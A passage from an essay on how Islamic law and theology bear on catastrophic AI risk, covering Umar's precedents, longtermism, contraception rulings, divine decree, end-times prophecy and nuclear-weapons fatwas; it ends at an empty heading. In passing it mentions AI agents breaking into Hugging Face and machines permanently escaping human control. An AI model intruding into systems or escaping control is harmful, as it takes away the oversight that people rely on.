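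After some days of argument, Umar found his proof in Qur'an 59:7-10. The passage concerns property that God gives the Prophet from the people of the towns, and says it must not circulate only among the rich. It then names the emigrants from Mecca, the believers of Medina who took them in, and "those who came after them". Umar understood the last phrase to include all later Muslims, which gave them a share in the land.

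Umar's critics had a reasonable case, because the verse just before this passage describes property Muslims gained without a battle, whereas the army in Iraq had fought for the land. The schools of law never agreed on what the decision meant. Malik held that conquered land belongs to the Muslims in common. Abu Hanifa left the choice to the ruler. Al-Shafi'i thought the soldiers were entitled to the land and that Umar must have obtained their consent. If al-Shafi'i was right, the precedent supports only the undisputed point that people may give up their own property for the sake of later generations.

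On the other two readings, Umar's decision shows that a ruler may hold back a benefit from people who have a strong claim to it, over their protests, because others will need it later. A government that delayed a profitable AI model to protect its citizens' grandchildren could fairly cite Umar. But the soldiers lost only farmland, kept the rest of the spoils, and did not die as a result, so the case is much weaker support for a delay that leads to patients' deaths. It is also hard to know how much weight Umar gave to future people alone, since revenue from the land also paid the garrisons and supported the poor of his own day.

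Umar assumed there would be later Muslims and asked what they would live on, so his decision does not establish a duty to bring anyone into existence.

### From considering future people to counting them equally

Longtermism is the view that people in the distant future matter morally as much as people alive now. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. William MacAskill made the best-known case for it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a review in *Critical Muslim*, he invites readers to imagine "vast human happiness on future worlds".

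*Unveiling the Longtermism Framework in Islam*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum between mid-2023 and mid-2024 under the name Zayn A, argues that Islam taught longtermist ideas 1,400 years ago. The post covers fairly new ground, since most others under the forum's topic *EA and Islam* are about charitable giving.

Zayn A argues that Muslims have a duty to care about future people, because the Prophet and the first caliphs thought about them and Muslims must follow their example. From this duty, Zayn A concludes that future people matter as much as the living.

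The evidence for the first step is good, and much of it also appears in Furber. The second step needs some care, because a caliph can consider future people without imposing a duty on everyone else. Still, Umar's decision and the protection of lineage make some duty of this kind quite plausible.

The last step does not follow. A man writing his will may consider his children, his cousins and the poor of his town without giving them equal shares. Umar considered later Muslims but still gave the present army all the movable spoils. Zayn A says the decision benefited later people much more than the living, but nobody at the time compared the two benefits, and the objectors complained that later people were getting anything at all.

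Zayn A also cites a saying that believers who saw the Prophet are blessed, and that those who believe without seeing him are blessed seven times over. Zayn A infers that Muslims must safeguard the interests of such blessed people. The saying praises faith that does not depend on sight. If it did measure moral importance, it would have implications that no longtermist believes, namely that a future Muslim counts as much as seven companions of the Prophet and that a future unbeliever might count for nothing.

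Zayn A also relies on the protection of life, reasoning that the law aims to protect life in general and does not limit this aim to the living. Zayn A concedes in the post that the law does not expressly include future lives either. Furber considered the same purpose and concluded that it hardly applies to possible people.

A reader commenting under the post suggested a different argument, that belief in the Day of Judgement is the best example of longtermism. Zayn A replied that this claim was unfeasible. He was right to be cautious, because a believer who prepares for judgement is looking after his own distant future, which is different from caring about people who will live after him.

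"Equally" can also mean different things. Al-Sarakhsi's view that God gives every human being inviolability at birth implies that a child born in 2500 will be as inviolable as any child today. That is reason enough not to bury something now that will poison her. A much stronger claim is that if people die out in 2400 and she is never born, her absence counts like a death.

That stronger claim would change the result in the example of the two-year delay. When only people now alive counted, the delay had to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.024 percentage points to justify 2 million deaths. If a jurist also counts 8.2 trillion future people, a thousand times the number now alive, and treats their never existing as death, the threshold falls to about 0.000024 percentage points. No test could detect so small a change, and almost any promise of greater safety would justify letting the 2 million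 die.

### Whether never being born is a harm

Classical jurists discussed contraception, which prevents possible people from existing, though they did not discuss trillions of possible people. The method they knew best was withdrawal ('azl). Jabir, a companion of the Prophet, said that people practised it while the Qur'an was being revealed. Most jurists permitted it.

Al-Ghazali argued in the *Ihya'* that withdrawal is not like abortion or killing an infant, because those are offences against something that already exists. Once the seed has settled in the womb and is ready to receive life, destroying it is an offence, which becomes graver as the pregnancy advances and is gravest after birth. He compared the man's seed to an offer that the other party has not yet accepted, which can be withdrawn without breaking a contract. In his view, a couple who practise withdrawal only pass up something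 better, like a man who sits in a mosque without praying.

The strongest contrary evidence is a report in which the Prophet calls withdrawal a hidden form of burying infants alive. Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), a Zahiri, forbade withdrawal because of this report. But in another report the Prophet rejects almost the same description. Most jurists preferred that report or took the first as mild disapproval.

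Most jurists also thought a husband needed his free wife's agreement to practise withdrawal, because she had a right to have children. So they recognised that preventing a birth could wrong the wife, rather than the child who might have been born.

Under Islamic law, someone who strikes a pregnant woman and makes her miscarry owes compensation of a twentieth of the full blood money, but someone who uses contraception owes nothing. If a man dies while his wife is pregnant, the heirs must keep back a share for the child, who inherits it if born alive. An endowment can also benefit people not yet conceived, as when a founder leaves the income of an orchard to his descendants for as long as there are any. If the line ends, the income goes to someone else, often the poor, and courts hear no claims on behalf of descendants who never existed.

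Under these rulings, future people have rights only if they come to exist. This suggests that failing to exist does not harm the person who would have existed, and that a jurist could not treat extinction as worse in proportion to the number of people it would prevent from existing.

The permission for contraception does not extend to ending procreation altogether. Ibn Ashur wanted the community to prevent men from being castrated and women from remaining celibate for life, and normally to forbid operations that sterilise women. Al-Shatibi's distinction reconciles these rules, because each couple may decide against another child but humanity as a whole may not decide to stop having children. The community therefore has a duty to bring new people into existence. It owes that duty to God, or to itself, and a steady supply of children is enough to fulfil it. No one has to make the population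 as large as possible, although the Prophet encouraged Muslims to marry and have many children.

By these standards, the sterilising virus would still have victims among people already alive. Jurists awarded the full blood money, as for a death, when someone destroyed both of a man's testicles, and they gave a wife a right to children that her husband could not set aside without asking her. Whoever released the virus would inflict an injury of that gravity on billions of people.

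## God's decree and the end of the world as objections

Some Muslims would say on religious grounds that AI cannot wipe out humanity. Muslims believe that history ends with the Last Hour, when God destroys the present world, raises the dead and judges them. A believer can argue that God alone decides when this happens, that certain events must come first, and that God has promised to save the Muslim community from total destruction. The believer may add that anyone who worries about human extinction does not trust God enough.

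### God alone knows the Hour

In Qur'an 7:187, God tells Muhammad to answer those who ask when the Hour will arrive that only his Lord knows, and that it will come upon them unexpectedly. Qur'an 31:34 repeats that this knowledge belongs to God. IslamWeb's fatwa *Only Allaah Knows when and how the (final) Hour will come* cites both verses and adds that even the Prophet could not answer when the angel Gabriel asked him about the Hour. It also rejects as baseless the belief that the universe will perish through natural causes. On this view, anyone who estimates the probability of extinction by 2100 is guessing at something God kept from His own prophet. Engineering work meant to prevent extinction is likewise an attempt to change a date that God has fixed.

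But if nobody knows when the end will come, nobody can know that humanity will survive this century. Qur'an 31:34 also says that no soul knows in what land it will die, and Muslims do not conclude that they may stop seeing doctors. Most Sunni theologians hold that a murdered man dies at the time God appointed for him and that the murderer is still guilty. By the same reasoning, an appointed end for humanity would not excuse a company that brought it about.

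In a 2025 article on AI, Lawal Ibraheem Olaniyi, a Nigerian engineering graduate, compares AI with the project that built the atomic bomb. He accepts both that God created the heavens and the earth for a fixed term and that people must not cast themselves into ruin with their own hands. He quotes a verse for each belief, the second being Qur'an 2:195. That verse is about spending in God's cause, so he extends it by applying it to AI, but the two beliefs are compatible.

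Theologians argued for centuries about how much God's decree leaves to people. As Euchi explains, the Jabriyya thought that a person has no more will than a feather in the wind, while the Mu'tazila held that people create their own acts. The Ash'aris, a leading Sunni school, took a middle position in which God creates each act but the person "acquires" it and is therefore responsible for it. The philosopher Ibn Rushd attributed acts to human will working together with outside causes that God has arranged. Of these views, only the Jabriyya's makes precaution look pointless, and it would make ordinary acts such as eating look pointless too.

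### The plague of Amwas

The best-known reply to the argument from decree comes from the caliph Umar. In 638 or 639, plague struck the Muslim army at Amwas (ancient Emmaus) in Palestine. Dols (1977), in *The Plague of 'Amwas 638 or 639CE*, gives the chroniclers' figure of about 25,000 dead soldiers and says the disease spread through Syria to Iraq and Egypt.

According to *Sahih al-Bukhari 5729*, Umar was on his way to Syria when his commanders, led by Abu 'Ubayda, met him at Sargh and told him about the epidemic. He first consulted the early emigrants from Mecca. Some said he had set out for a purpose and should not abandon it, while others said he should not lead the Prophet's companions, who were with him, into an epidemic. He then asked the believers of Medina, who were divided in the same way. Finally he called the elders of Quraysh, the Prophet's tribe, who had emigrated at the time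 of the conquest of Mecca. They all advised him to turn back, and he announced that he would leave in the morning.

Abu 'Ubayda asked Umar whether he was running away from what God had ordained. Umar said he wished someone else had asked, and answered, "we are running from what Allah had ordained to what Allah has ordained." He asked Abu 'Ubayda to imagine taking camels down into a valley with one green side and one dry side. Whichever side he grazed them on, he would do so by God's decree.

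Umar accepted God's decree but denied that anyone could use it to decide what to do. The herdsman cannot know in advance which side God has decreed, and whichever he chooses will turn out to be the decreed one. The decree therefore gives him no reason to prefer the dry side, so he may as well choose by the grass. A minister deciding whether to test an AI model is in the same position.

'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf, who had been away on an errand, then arrived and said he had heard the Prophet say that people who hear of plague in a land should not go there, and that people already there should not flee from it. Umar thanked God and returned to Medina.

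In this account, Umar decided to turn back before he heard the Prophet's instruction, on the advice of people who mostly disagreed. His decision is therefore a good precedent for officials who must act on a danger while experts are divided. But Umar's grandson Salim said that he turned back because of 'Abd al-Rahman's report. If Salim was right, Umar was following a text, and the precedent is less useful to officials who have no text to follow.

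The argument continued despite this story. Dols lists three beliefs that shaped later discussion: that plague was a mercy and a martyrdom for faithful Muslims, that nobody should enter or flee a stricken land, and that disease comes directly from God and not by contagion. People did not always act on these beliefs. Abu Musa al-Ash'ari, who had been in Syria with Abu 'Ubayda, asked visitors not to stay at his house because someone there had plague. He also defended people who fled, citing Umar's decision.

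Jurists still disagreed about quarantine in the nineteenth century. Schriber describes a Maliki scholar in Tunis who forbade it as flight from God's decree, and a Hanafi scholar there who permitted it. The judge of Marrakesh, Ibn Khadra, agreed with the Maliki. Opponents of quarantine could cite the Prophet's words against leaving a stricken land, but this is a poor argument because quarantine also keeps people from going in or out.

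The Prophet is said to have given much the same answer as Umar. In a report in al-Tirmidhi's chapter *Ruqyah and Medicine; Nothing Can Alter Allah's Decree*, a man asks whether healing prayers, medicines and precautions can avert anything God has decreed, and the Prophet replies that they are part of the decree. Al-Tirmidhi graded the report good and sound, but the modern scholars al-Albani and Zubair Ali Zai considered it weak. Umar's reply has the better source because it appears in al-Bukhari's *Sahih*, the collection of hadith (reports about the Prophet) that Sunnis trust most.

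### Trust in God and the tied camel

Even if precaution does not defy the decree, it might still show a lack of tawakkul (trust in God). Some early ascetics refused remedies for this reason. *Revival of Religious Learnings*, an English version of al-Ghazali's *Ihya'*, tells of Sa'id ibn Jubayr, whose mother made him swear to see a healer after a scorpion stung him. He kept his oath by holding out the hand that had not been stung. Ahmad ibn Hanbal accepted that people who firmly follow the path of trust may refuse treatment, though in other reports he calls treatment permissible or even obligatory.

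The historian al-Nasiri feared that quarantine would weaken ordinary people's faith. Someone could have the same fear about a public that expects an AI safety institute to save humanity.

The usual reply is the Prophet's advice to a man who asked whether to tie his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. The Prophet told him to tie it and trust in God.

Critics did not all accept this report. Al-Tirmidhi included a version from the companion Anas ibn Malik in his collection as *Hadith 2517*, but noted that he knew only one chain of transmission from Anas. He also recorded that an earlier critic, Yahya al-Qattan, had rejected it. Al-Albani graded it fair. *Hadith on Tawakkul* (Abu Amina Elias, 2023) gives a separate version from 'Amr ibn Umayya, which the editor al-Arna'ut also graded fair. Two independent versions make the saying reasonably reliable, though less secure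 than the account of Umar at Sargh.

The saying about tying one's camel establishes that a person can take precautions and still trust God. It does not settle how much precaution is enough, because tying a camel takes almost no effort, while a precaution such as delaying a medicine may lead to deaths.

The Egyptian scholar al-Qastallani (d. 1517) went further and considered precaution a duty. Qur'an 4:102 allows soldiers to lay down their weapons in rain or sickness but requires them to stay on guard. According to Schriber, al-Qastallani inferred from this verse that people must guard against all presumable harms, and gave as examples treating illness, avoiding plague and not sitting under a leaning wall. His word for "presumable" (maznuna) comes from the jurists' term for conjecture, so the duty probably does not extend to baseless fears. Al-Nasiri quoted al-Qastallani with approval, so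 even al-Nasiri did not think all precaution was faithless.

Sa'id ibn Jubayr also risked only his own life, whereas an official who skipped a safety test out of trust in God would be risking other people's. At Sargh, the elders of Quraysh told Umar not to take "the people" into the epidemic, and nobody suggested that he could show his faith by exposing them to it. Abu 'Ubayda accepted the danger for himself. Dols reports that when Umar summoned him to Medina on a pretext to get him away from the plague, Abu 'Ubayda saw through it and stayed with his soldiers.

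### Planting a seedling as the Hour arrives

A fatalist may say there is no point in working for a future that God is about to end. Al-Bukhari collected several reports against this attitude in a book on good conduct, under the heading *Attending to this world*. In one, the Prophet says that if the Hour comes while someone is holding a palm shoot, he should plant it if he has time.

In another report, some men slaughtered their newborn foals because they did not expect to live long enough to ride them. Umar wrote to tell them to take care of what God had provided, since there was still time. A third report concerns the Dajjal, the false messiah whom Muslims expect before the end. 'Abdullah ibn Salam, a companion of the Prophet, says that anyone who is planting palms when the Dajjal appears should finish, because people will still need a livelihood afterwards. HADITH.One's *Al-Adab Al-Mufrad*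 gives al-Albani's gradings, which are sound for the reports about the palm shoot and Umar's letter but weak for the one about the Dajjal.

A palm takes years to bear fruit, so a shoot planted as the world ends will feed nobody, but the planter still has a duty to do useful work while he can. By analogy, an engineer who thinks disaster is coming anyway should keep testing models. But planting a palm harms no one and does not delay the Hour, so the saying is poor support for an expensive measure that has little chance of working.

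Umar's letter is closer to ordinary decisions about AI. The men with the foals destroyed something useful because they assumed their own future was short. Parents who neglected their children's education because they expected AI to kill everyone would be making a similar mistake.

### The signs before the Hour

The prophecies about the end raise a harder objection, because they concern what can happen and not only how a believer should behave. In a report from Muslim's *Sahih*, which Sunnis trust almost as much as al-Bukhari's, the Prophet says that the Hour will not come until people have seen ten signs. *Major signs of the Day of Judgement* lists them:

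- smoke
- the Dajjal
- a beast
- the sun rising in the west
- the descent of Jesus
- Gog and Magog
- three landslides, in the east, in the west and in Arabia
- a fire in Yemen that drives people to their place of gathering

IslamContent's *The Major Signs of the Day of Judgment* separates these from many minor signs, a good number of which have already occurred. Muslims who take the reports literally generally expect the major signs in the future. People must still be alive for the Dajjal to deceive them and for the fire to drive them. If an AI system killed everyone next year, these things could not happen and the Prophet would have been wrong. A Muslim who believes that he spoke the truth and meant these signs literally must conclude that humanity will not die out first.

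This argument is valid, and better evidence about AI would not refute it. A believer cannot avoid it by distinguishing the Hour, which is the end of the universe, from an AI disaster, which would leave the stars and planets in place. That distinction makes the problem worse, because the disaster would leave no people to see the signs.

However, knowing that something will survive does not release people from the duty to protect it. In Qur'an 15:9 God promises to preserve the revelation. Abu Bakr still had the Qur'an collected in writing, and Muslims do not accuse him of doubting the promise. God may likewise use people who test dangerous machines to keep humanity alive until the signs of the end appear.

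Some believers do not need this reply because they do not read the signs literally. Muhammad Asad (d. 1992), who translated the Qur'an into English, understood the Dajjal as an image of modern materialist civilisation. Ahmadis, whom most other Muslims do not accept as Muslims, believe that the founder of their movement fulfilled the prophecy of Jesus's return. An article in their newspaper Al Hakam connects the smoke with the mushroom cloud of a nuclear bomb. If the signs are symbols, or have partly happened, they do not guarantee that humanity will survive this century.

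### The promise to the Muslim community

Muslim's *Sahih* also contains a promise about Muslims in particular. In *The Book of Tribulations and Portents of the Last Hour*, the Prophet asks God not to destroy his community by famine and not to let an outside enemy destroy it "root and branch". God grants both requests, even if people from every part of the world join forces against the Muslims, but adds that Muslims will kill and imprison one another. *Hadith on Ummah* (Abu Amina Elias, 2014) translates a shorter version, in which God grants protection from famine and drowning but refuses to prevent bloodshed among Muslims. A believer could argue that a hostile AI system is the kind of outside enemy God has promised to stop.

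Abdul Aziz Alvi's commentary on *Hadith 2889* explains that the promise covers only a famine that reaches the whole community and an enemy that overcomes all Muslims, so a famine in one country or a conquest of several does not break it. Neither version mentions disease, so an engineered pandemic is not obviously covered. The plague of Amwas killed companions of the Prophet six or seven years after his death.

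The exception for Muslims who kill one another could also apply to AI. If jurists regard an AI system as a tool, the enemy is whoever uses it, and that person might be a Muslim fighting other Muslims.

Scholars also read the promise as conditional. In the translation on IslamContent, God will hold back the outside enemy "until" Muslims kill and capture each other. The commentary there says that the protection depended on Muslims avoiding internal conflict, a condition they broke when civil war followed the killing of the caliph 'Uthman in 656. On that reading, Muslims cannot rely on the promise today.

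The same page includes an addition from another collector, al-Burqani, in which one group of Muslims will uphold the truth until God's command comes. This seems to guarantee that some Muslims will survive, but the group could be small. None of these reports contains any promise to the roughly six billion people who are not Muslims.

### Billions of deaths without extinction

If a jurist accepts the literal reading in full, humanity must last until the signs appear, and so must some Muslims. The duty to protect life would still apply fully to a disaster like Parfit's smaller war, which kills 99% of people. Such a disaster would kill more than eight billion people but leave enough survivors for every prophecy to come true, including about 20 million Muslims if all groups died at the same rate.

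The arithmetic of weighing hardly changes either. If the disaster in the example of the two-year delay killed 99% of people instead of everyone, each percentage point of risk would count as about 81 million expected deaths instead of 82 million. But a jurist cannot simply apply a forecaster's figure for extinction to near-extinction. If God will not allow a certain machine to kill everyone, He might stop it after a billion deaths or before the first, and the jurist cannot tell which from the prophecies. The jurist therefore needs separate evidence about disasters that leave survivors, and some exists, particularly for pandemics.

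A literalist can reply that God has ruled out extinction until the signs of the end of the world have come. This greatly weakens arguments that depend on extinction alone, including the appeal to protection of lineage and the claim that trillions of future people would never exist.

It is harder to say whether end-times prophecy rules out a permanent loss of human control over AI. Literalists expect Jesus to return and rule justly, so they may doubt that machines could keep power forever. But the reports of his return give no date, and people could live under machine rule for centuries before then.

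## Muslim rulings and statements on nuclear weapons and AI

Muslim jurists have already had to rule on nuclear weapons, which could kill millions of people in a day. They disagreed about whether a state may own a weapon that it might never be allowed to use. Their arguments are the nearest thing to a precedent for AI.

### The case for prohibition

Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989 to 2026, issued the best-known Muslim ruling against nuclear weapons. *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) dates his fatwa to the early 2000s. In August 2005, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Islam forbids producing, stockpiling and using nuclear weapons.

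Commentators dispute what Khamenei forbade. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that Khamenei banned only the use of nuclear weapons, and that Iran falsely presented this as a ban on the bomb. Isfahani works for a group that opposes the Iranian government. Khamenei's 2010 message to a disarmament conference supports this reading, since it called the use of nuclear weapons forbidden and did not mention owning them. But in 2012 he called possession a grave sin, and in 2019 he said it made no sense to build and store weapons whose use Islam absolutely forbids. By the 2019 reasoning, production is wrong because it serves a use that is wrong in itself, which is close to the legal principle of blocking the means.

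Iranian jurists who defended the ruling cited Qur'an 2:205, which condemns a man who goes about the land destroying crops and offspring. The Arabic word for offspring, *nasl*, is also the word translated as "lineage" in the protection of lineage. They also cited a report that the Prophet forbade poisoning the land of the polytheists. Both texts concern harm that an attacker cannot confine to enemy soldiers, so they apply naturally to radioactive fallout.

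Iran had faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked its soldiers and civilians with chemical weapons. Mohsen Rafighdoost, a wartime minister, later told the journalist Gareth Porter that Ayatollah Khomeini, Khamenei's predecessor, had refused on religious grounds to let him produce such weapons. However, in 1998 Iran admitted that it had developed a limited chemical capability late in the war as a deterrent, but said it had never used it. If both accounts are true, the religious objection stopped Iran from using the weapons but not from acquiring them.

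Sunni jurists can make much the same case. All the schools forbid deliberately killing women and children in war, and a nuclear bomb dropped on a city kills them in huge numbers. The political scientist Sohail Hashmi argued in 2004 that Muslims should renounce weapons of mass destruction altogether, largely because they could hardly use such weapons within these limits. A jurist could add that nuclear war destroys life, lineage and property, and that nobody may remove a harm by causing an equivalent one.

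### The case for deterrence

Supporters of possessing nuclear weapons usually start from Qur'an 8:60, which tells Muslims to prepare whatever force they can, including warhorses, to frighten God's enemy and theirs. They can also appeal to the protection of life, because deterring an attack prevents deaths. Ibn Ashur counted the defence of Muslim land and sovereignty as part of preserving religion, so they can invoke that purpose too, which ranks above protecting life. Pakistan, which first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, is the only Muslim-majority state that has them.

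Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, took a middle position when Ali Gomaa was grand mufti. It allowed a Muslim state to own weapons of mass destruction to deter attack but did not allow anyone to use them first. This position is attractive because it follows the Quranic verse on preparing force and still protects foreign civilians in peacetime.

But deterrence works only if the enemy believes that the state might fire. Al-Ghazali let the army kill the captives because this would save the community, whereas retaliating after the community has been destroyed would kill more civilians and save nobody. A supporter of deterrence can answer that a state may own the weapon, keep its intentions vague and never fire it, but this answer depends on deterrence never failing. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one war in 70 years would be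 1 − 0.99^70, or just over half. A jurist who considered only the coming year would call such a war a fancy, but if he considered a whole lifetime, he would have a preponderant belief that it would happen.

The Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd went much further in a 2003 treatise that permitted Muslims to use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. He argued that retaliation in kind allowed them to kill about ten million Americans. He also relied on the doctrine of human shields, which he stretched as al-Qaeda did.

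### The Iranian ruling in 2026

American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. After Khamenei's death, it was unclear whether the prohibition still applied. In Twelver Shi'ism, ordinary believers follow the rulings of a living jurist. Most jurists do not let believers start following a dead jurist, though many let existing followers continue with a living jurist's permission. A fatwa can therefore lose much of its force when its author dies. If the ban was instead a ruler's order to the state, it would presumably stand until a successor changed it. Khamenei was both a jurist and a ruler, so the difference hardly mattered while he was alive.

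Some Iranian politicians and clergy soon wanted a different ruling. *Iranian Lawmaker Calls For Obtaining a Nuclear Weapon* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the lawmaker Ahmad Naderi, who said in October that, judging by Mojtaba Khamenei's conduct, "his fatwa will be different". Isfahani reports that on 30 October a Friday prayer leader in Tehran called a revised nuclear doctrine "a national demand". Other officials continued to cite the old ruling. In July, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV had praised it as rooted in Qur'anic principles of justice and humanity in *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026).

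Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview published on 21 November that the country's nuclear doctrine had not changed. Gulf News' *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* reports that Mojtaba Khamenei had not issued a decree overturning his father's. The next day Mohammad Jafar Asadi, a senior general, said that rulings on making nuclear bombs may change with circumstances. According to Goldberg, Asadi acknowledged that he was not qualified to issue such a ruling.

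On 7 December the American commentator Tucker Carlson broadcast an interview with Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister. Hindustan Times' *‘No fatwa anymore’* (2026) took its headline from his answer about the ban. Akila News, a Gujarati news site, reports that he also said an agreement with Washington could still ensure that Iran never develops a nuclear weapon. Yet Press TV's *War, sanctions, talks* (2026) reports that he cited the fatwa in the interview to defend Iran's nuclear programme. By 8 December no qualified jurist had publicly replaced the prohibition, but Araghchi no longer treated it as binding.

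Asadi's claim that rulings can change has some basis in Islamic law, since dire need can temporarily permit a forbidden act. Anyone justifying the bomb on this ground would have to show that no lawful measure could protect Iran, and Araghchi's hope for an agreement suggests that his government thinks an agreement might. The Iranian state also has a broader doctrine. Khomeini wrote in January 1988 that the government could suspend even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage if the interest of the Islamic state required it. A ruler who accepts that view could also set aside a ban on nuclear weapons, whatever the status of the fatwa.

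This history is a caution for anyone who hopes for a fatwa against dangerous AI. One jurist's prohibition may not outlast him, and it is least secure when people in his country feel threatened and are most tempted to build the weapon. A treaty with inspections would probably last longer, because other states would have a reason to enforce it.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear warheads can deter or destroy but have no medical use, so a jurist can ban them without losing the kind of benefit given up by banning an AI model that could help doctors. The contrast is weaker for nuclear technology as a whole, because enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, while engineers have no equally clear way to tell a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

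Because states build nuclear weapons, Khamenei could speak to Iran's government about its own programme. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a scholar who issued a fatwa on it would have to persuade engineers and investors, many of whom are not Muslims, or governments that could regulate the companies.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how they could cause harm. The effects of a nuclear explosion on a city are well known, so the main uncertainty is whether somebody will cause one. With AI, experts dispute whether a catastrophe is possible, and one could happen without anyone deciding to kill. The nuclear prohibition therefore extends most easily to AI built for mass killing, such as a system for designing plague weapons. It gives much weaker support for banning a general model that its makers hope will be useful.

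The deterrence argument for nuclear weapons can also be applied to AI. An official in a Muslim country might cite Qur'an 8:60 and say that his country must build powerful AI because its rivals will. This is reasonable for AI that defends hospitals and banks against cyberattack. The argument fails for a system that nobody can control, because such a system, unlike a stored warhead, could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to the enemy.

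### What official bodies have ruled on AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is the body of jurists that serves the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, to which most Muslim-majority states belong. Its council met in Doha in May 2025 and adopted the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

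1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
2. The AI brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not involve threats to individual, societal or national security.
6. People use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The resolution contains nothing about mass death, extinction or loss of control. Its second and fifth conditions come closest. The fifth mentions only the security of the nation, but a jurist could easily apply it to a threat to all of humanity, since that would threaten every nation.

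The council did not say how likely a threat must be to break the fifth condition. If any possible threat is enough, the council has forbidden almost every general-purpose model, since a criminal could misuse any of them. If only an intended threat counts, the condition has little bearing on accidents. The council presumably meant something in between, and jurists would have to develop a standard from the older debates about preponderant belief and blocking the means.

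The condition on funding could affect investors such as the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund that took part in Anthropic's 2025 funding round. A Muslim investor who accepts the resolution should ask what a company plans to build with the money and whether it can show that the result will be safe. The council itself recommended only a study on whether AI can have legal personality, and specialised symposiums on AI and its ethics.

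Before it ruled, the council reviewed the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), cited here by the year of a journal reprint. ICESCO, an organisation of Muslim-majority states for education, science and culture, launched the charter with Saudi Arabia's AI authority in September 2024, and 53 member states approved it in March 2025. According to Zawya, its principles include integrity and fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety.

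In a background paper for education ministers, *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), ICESCO called for "precautionary prudence" in introducing AI, to avoid unintended harm. It also wanted humans to keep control of AI systems and people injured by AI to be able to obtain compensation. A government could build serious safety rules on these principles.

The charter outline in that paper does not mention catastrophe. This is a little surprising, because ICESCO's first listed source of inspiration is the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. ICESCO seems to have worried more about missing out. Its director-general warned that by 2030 the Islamic world would receive only 2% of AI's global benefits, and the paper says the charter is not meant to infringe on academic, industrial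 or commercial liberties.

ICESCO's remit probably explains much of this. Its experts concentrated on education, culture and science when they worked through future scenarios in September 2023. An education ministry would not normally plan for engineered pandemics either. National fatwa offices have also focused on their own profession. For example, Dar al-Ifta's international conference in Cairo in August 2025 was about training muftis in the age of AI.

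The Muslim World League, an international organisation based in Mecca, has been more general. Madhyamam's *Muslim World League chief calls for global AI ethics framework* reports that the League's secretary general, Mohammed al-Issa, warned of the risks of unregulated systems and called for a single global ethical framework. He was speaking at a conference in Fez on the future of human civilisation in the age of AI. Such a framework could include limits on dangerous systems, but his call does not commit the League to any particular limit.

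The two main texts date from 2024 and 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither discusses catastrophe, but they predate that event, so the omission is poor evidence that Muslim jurists have considered the danger and dismissed it. Still, nobody can yet cite a Fiqh Academy ruling that treats AI catastrophe as a threat to life.

### Individual writers

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is sceptical of AI companies' claims about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), he compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs seem alive and so helped to uphold a tyrant. He also compares AI models to the golden calf, which the Israelites made by melting down their own valuables. In his view, companies similarly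 melt down humanity's art and writing to make models that some people come close to worshipping.

Chaudhary proposes that people should keep the option to refuse AI, individually and collectively, without being disadvantaged. This option is most useful for preventing the gradual loss of human power, because a town that keeps its own clerks and teachers can still stop using an AI system that serves it badly. But one person's refusal would not protect against an engineered pandemic. Only collective refusal could help, and it would have to include the people building the dangerous model. Chaudhary does not say how a community could refuse on behalf of a company in another country.

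*Humility or Hubris*, a *Canadian Muslim Journal* editorial of 29 November 2026, responds to a public lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The editorial also cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10% if development continues unchecked.

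The editors describe two paths for AI. On the angelic path, it serves people humbly, as the angels in the Qur'an do what God commands. On the satanic path, its builders repeat the pride of Iblis (Satan), who refused to bow to Adam because he thought himself superior. The comparison helps explain why clever people might take reckless risks. It is less helpful as a standard for machines. Angels are safe because they obey God, but an AI system that did whatever its user commanded would also help a user who wanted to poison someone.

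The editorial is a moral appeal, not a legal opinion. The editors do not cite the protection of life or discuss how likely a harm must be. They concede that the figures are estimates, and they reject both panic and indifference. Even so, the editorial is a rare case of a Muslim publication treating human extinction from AI as a present concern and recommending policies to prevent it.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), concerns AI. The Shi'i scholar Sheikh Shomali gave a Muslim response to it in a lecture on 24 August, which is available as a video in Shafaqna's *AI, human dignity & the future of moral agency*. Judging by the title, he spoke about human dignity and moral agency, which bear more directly on people handing over their decisions to machines than on mass death.

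### Muslim voices in calls for a halt

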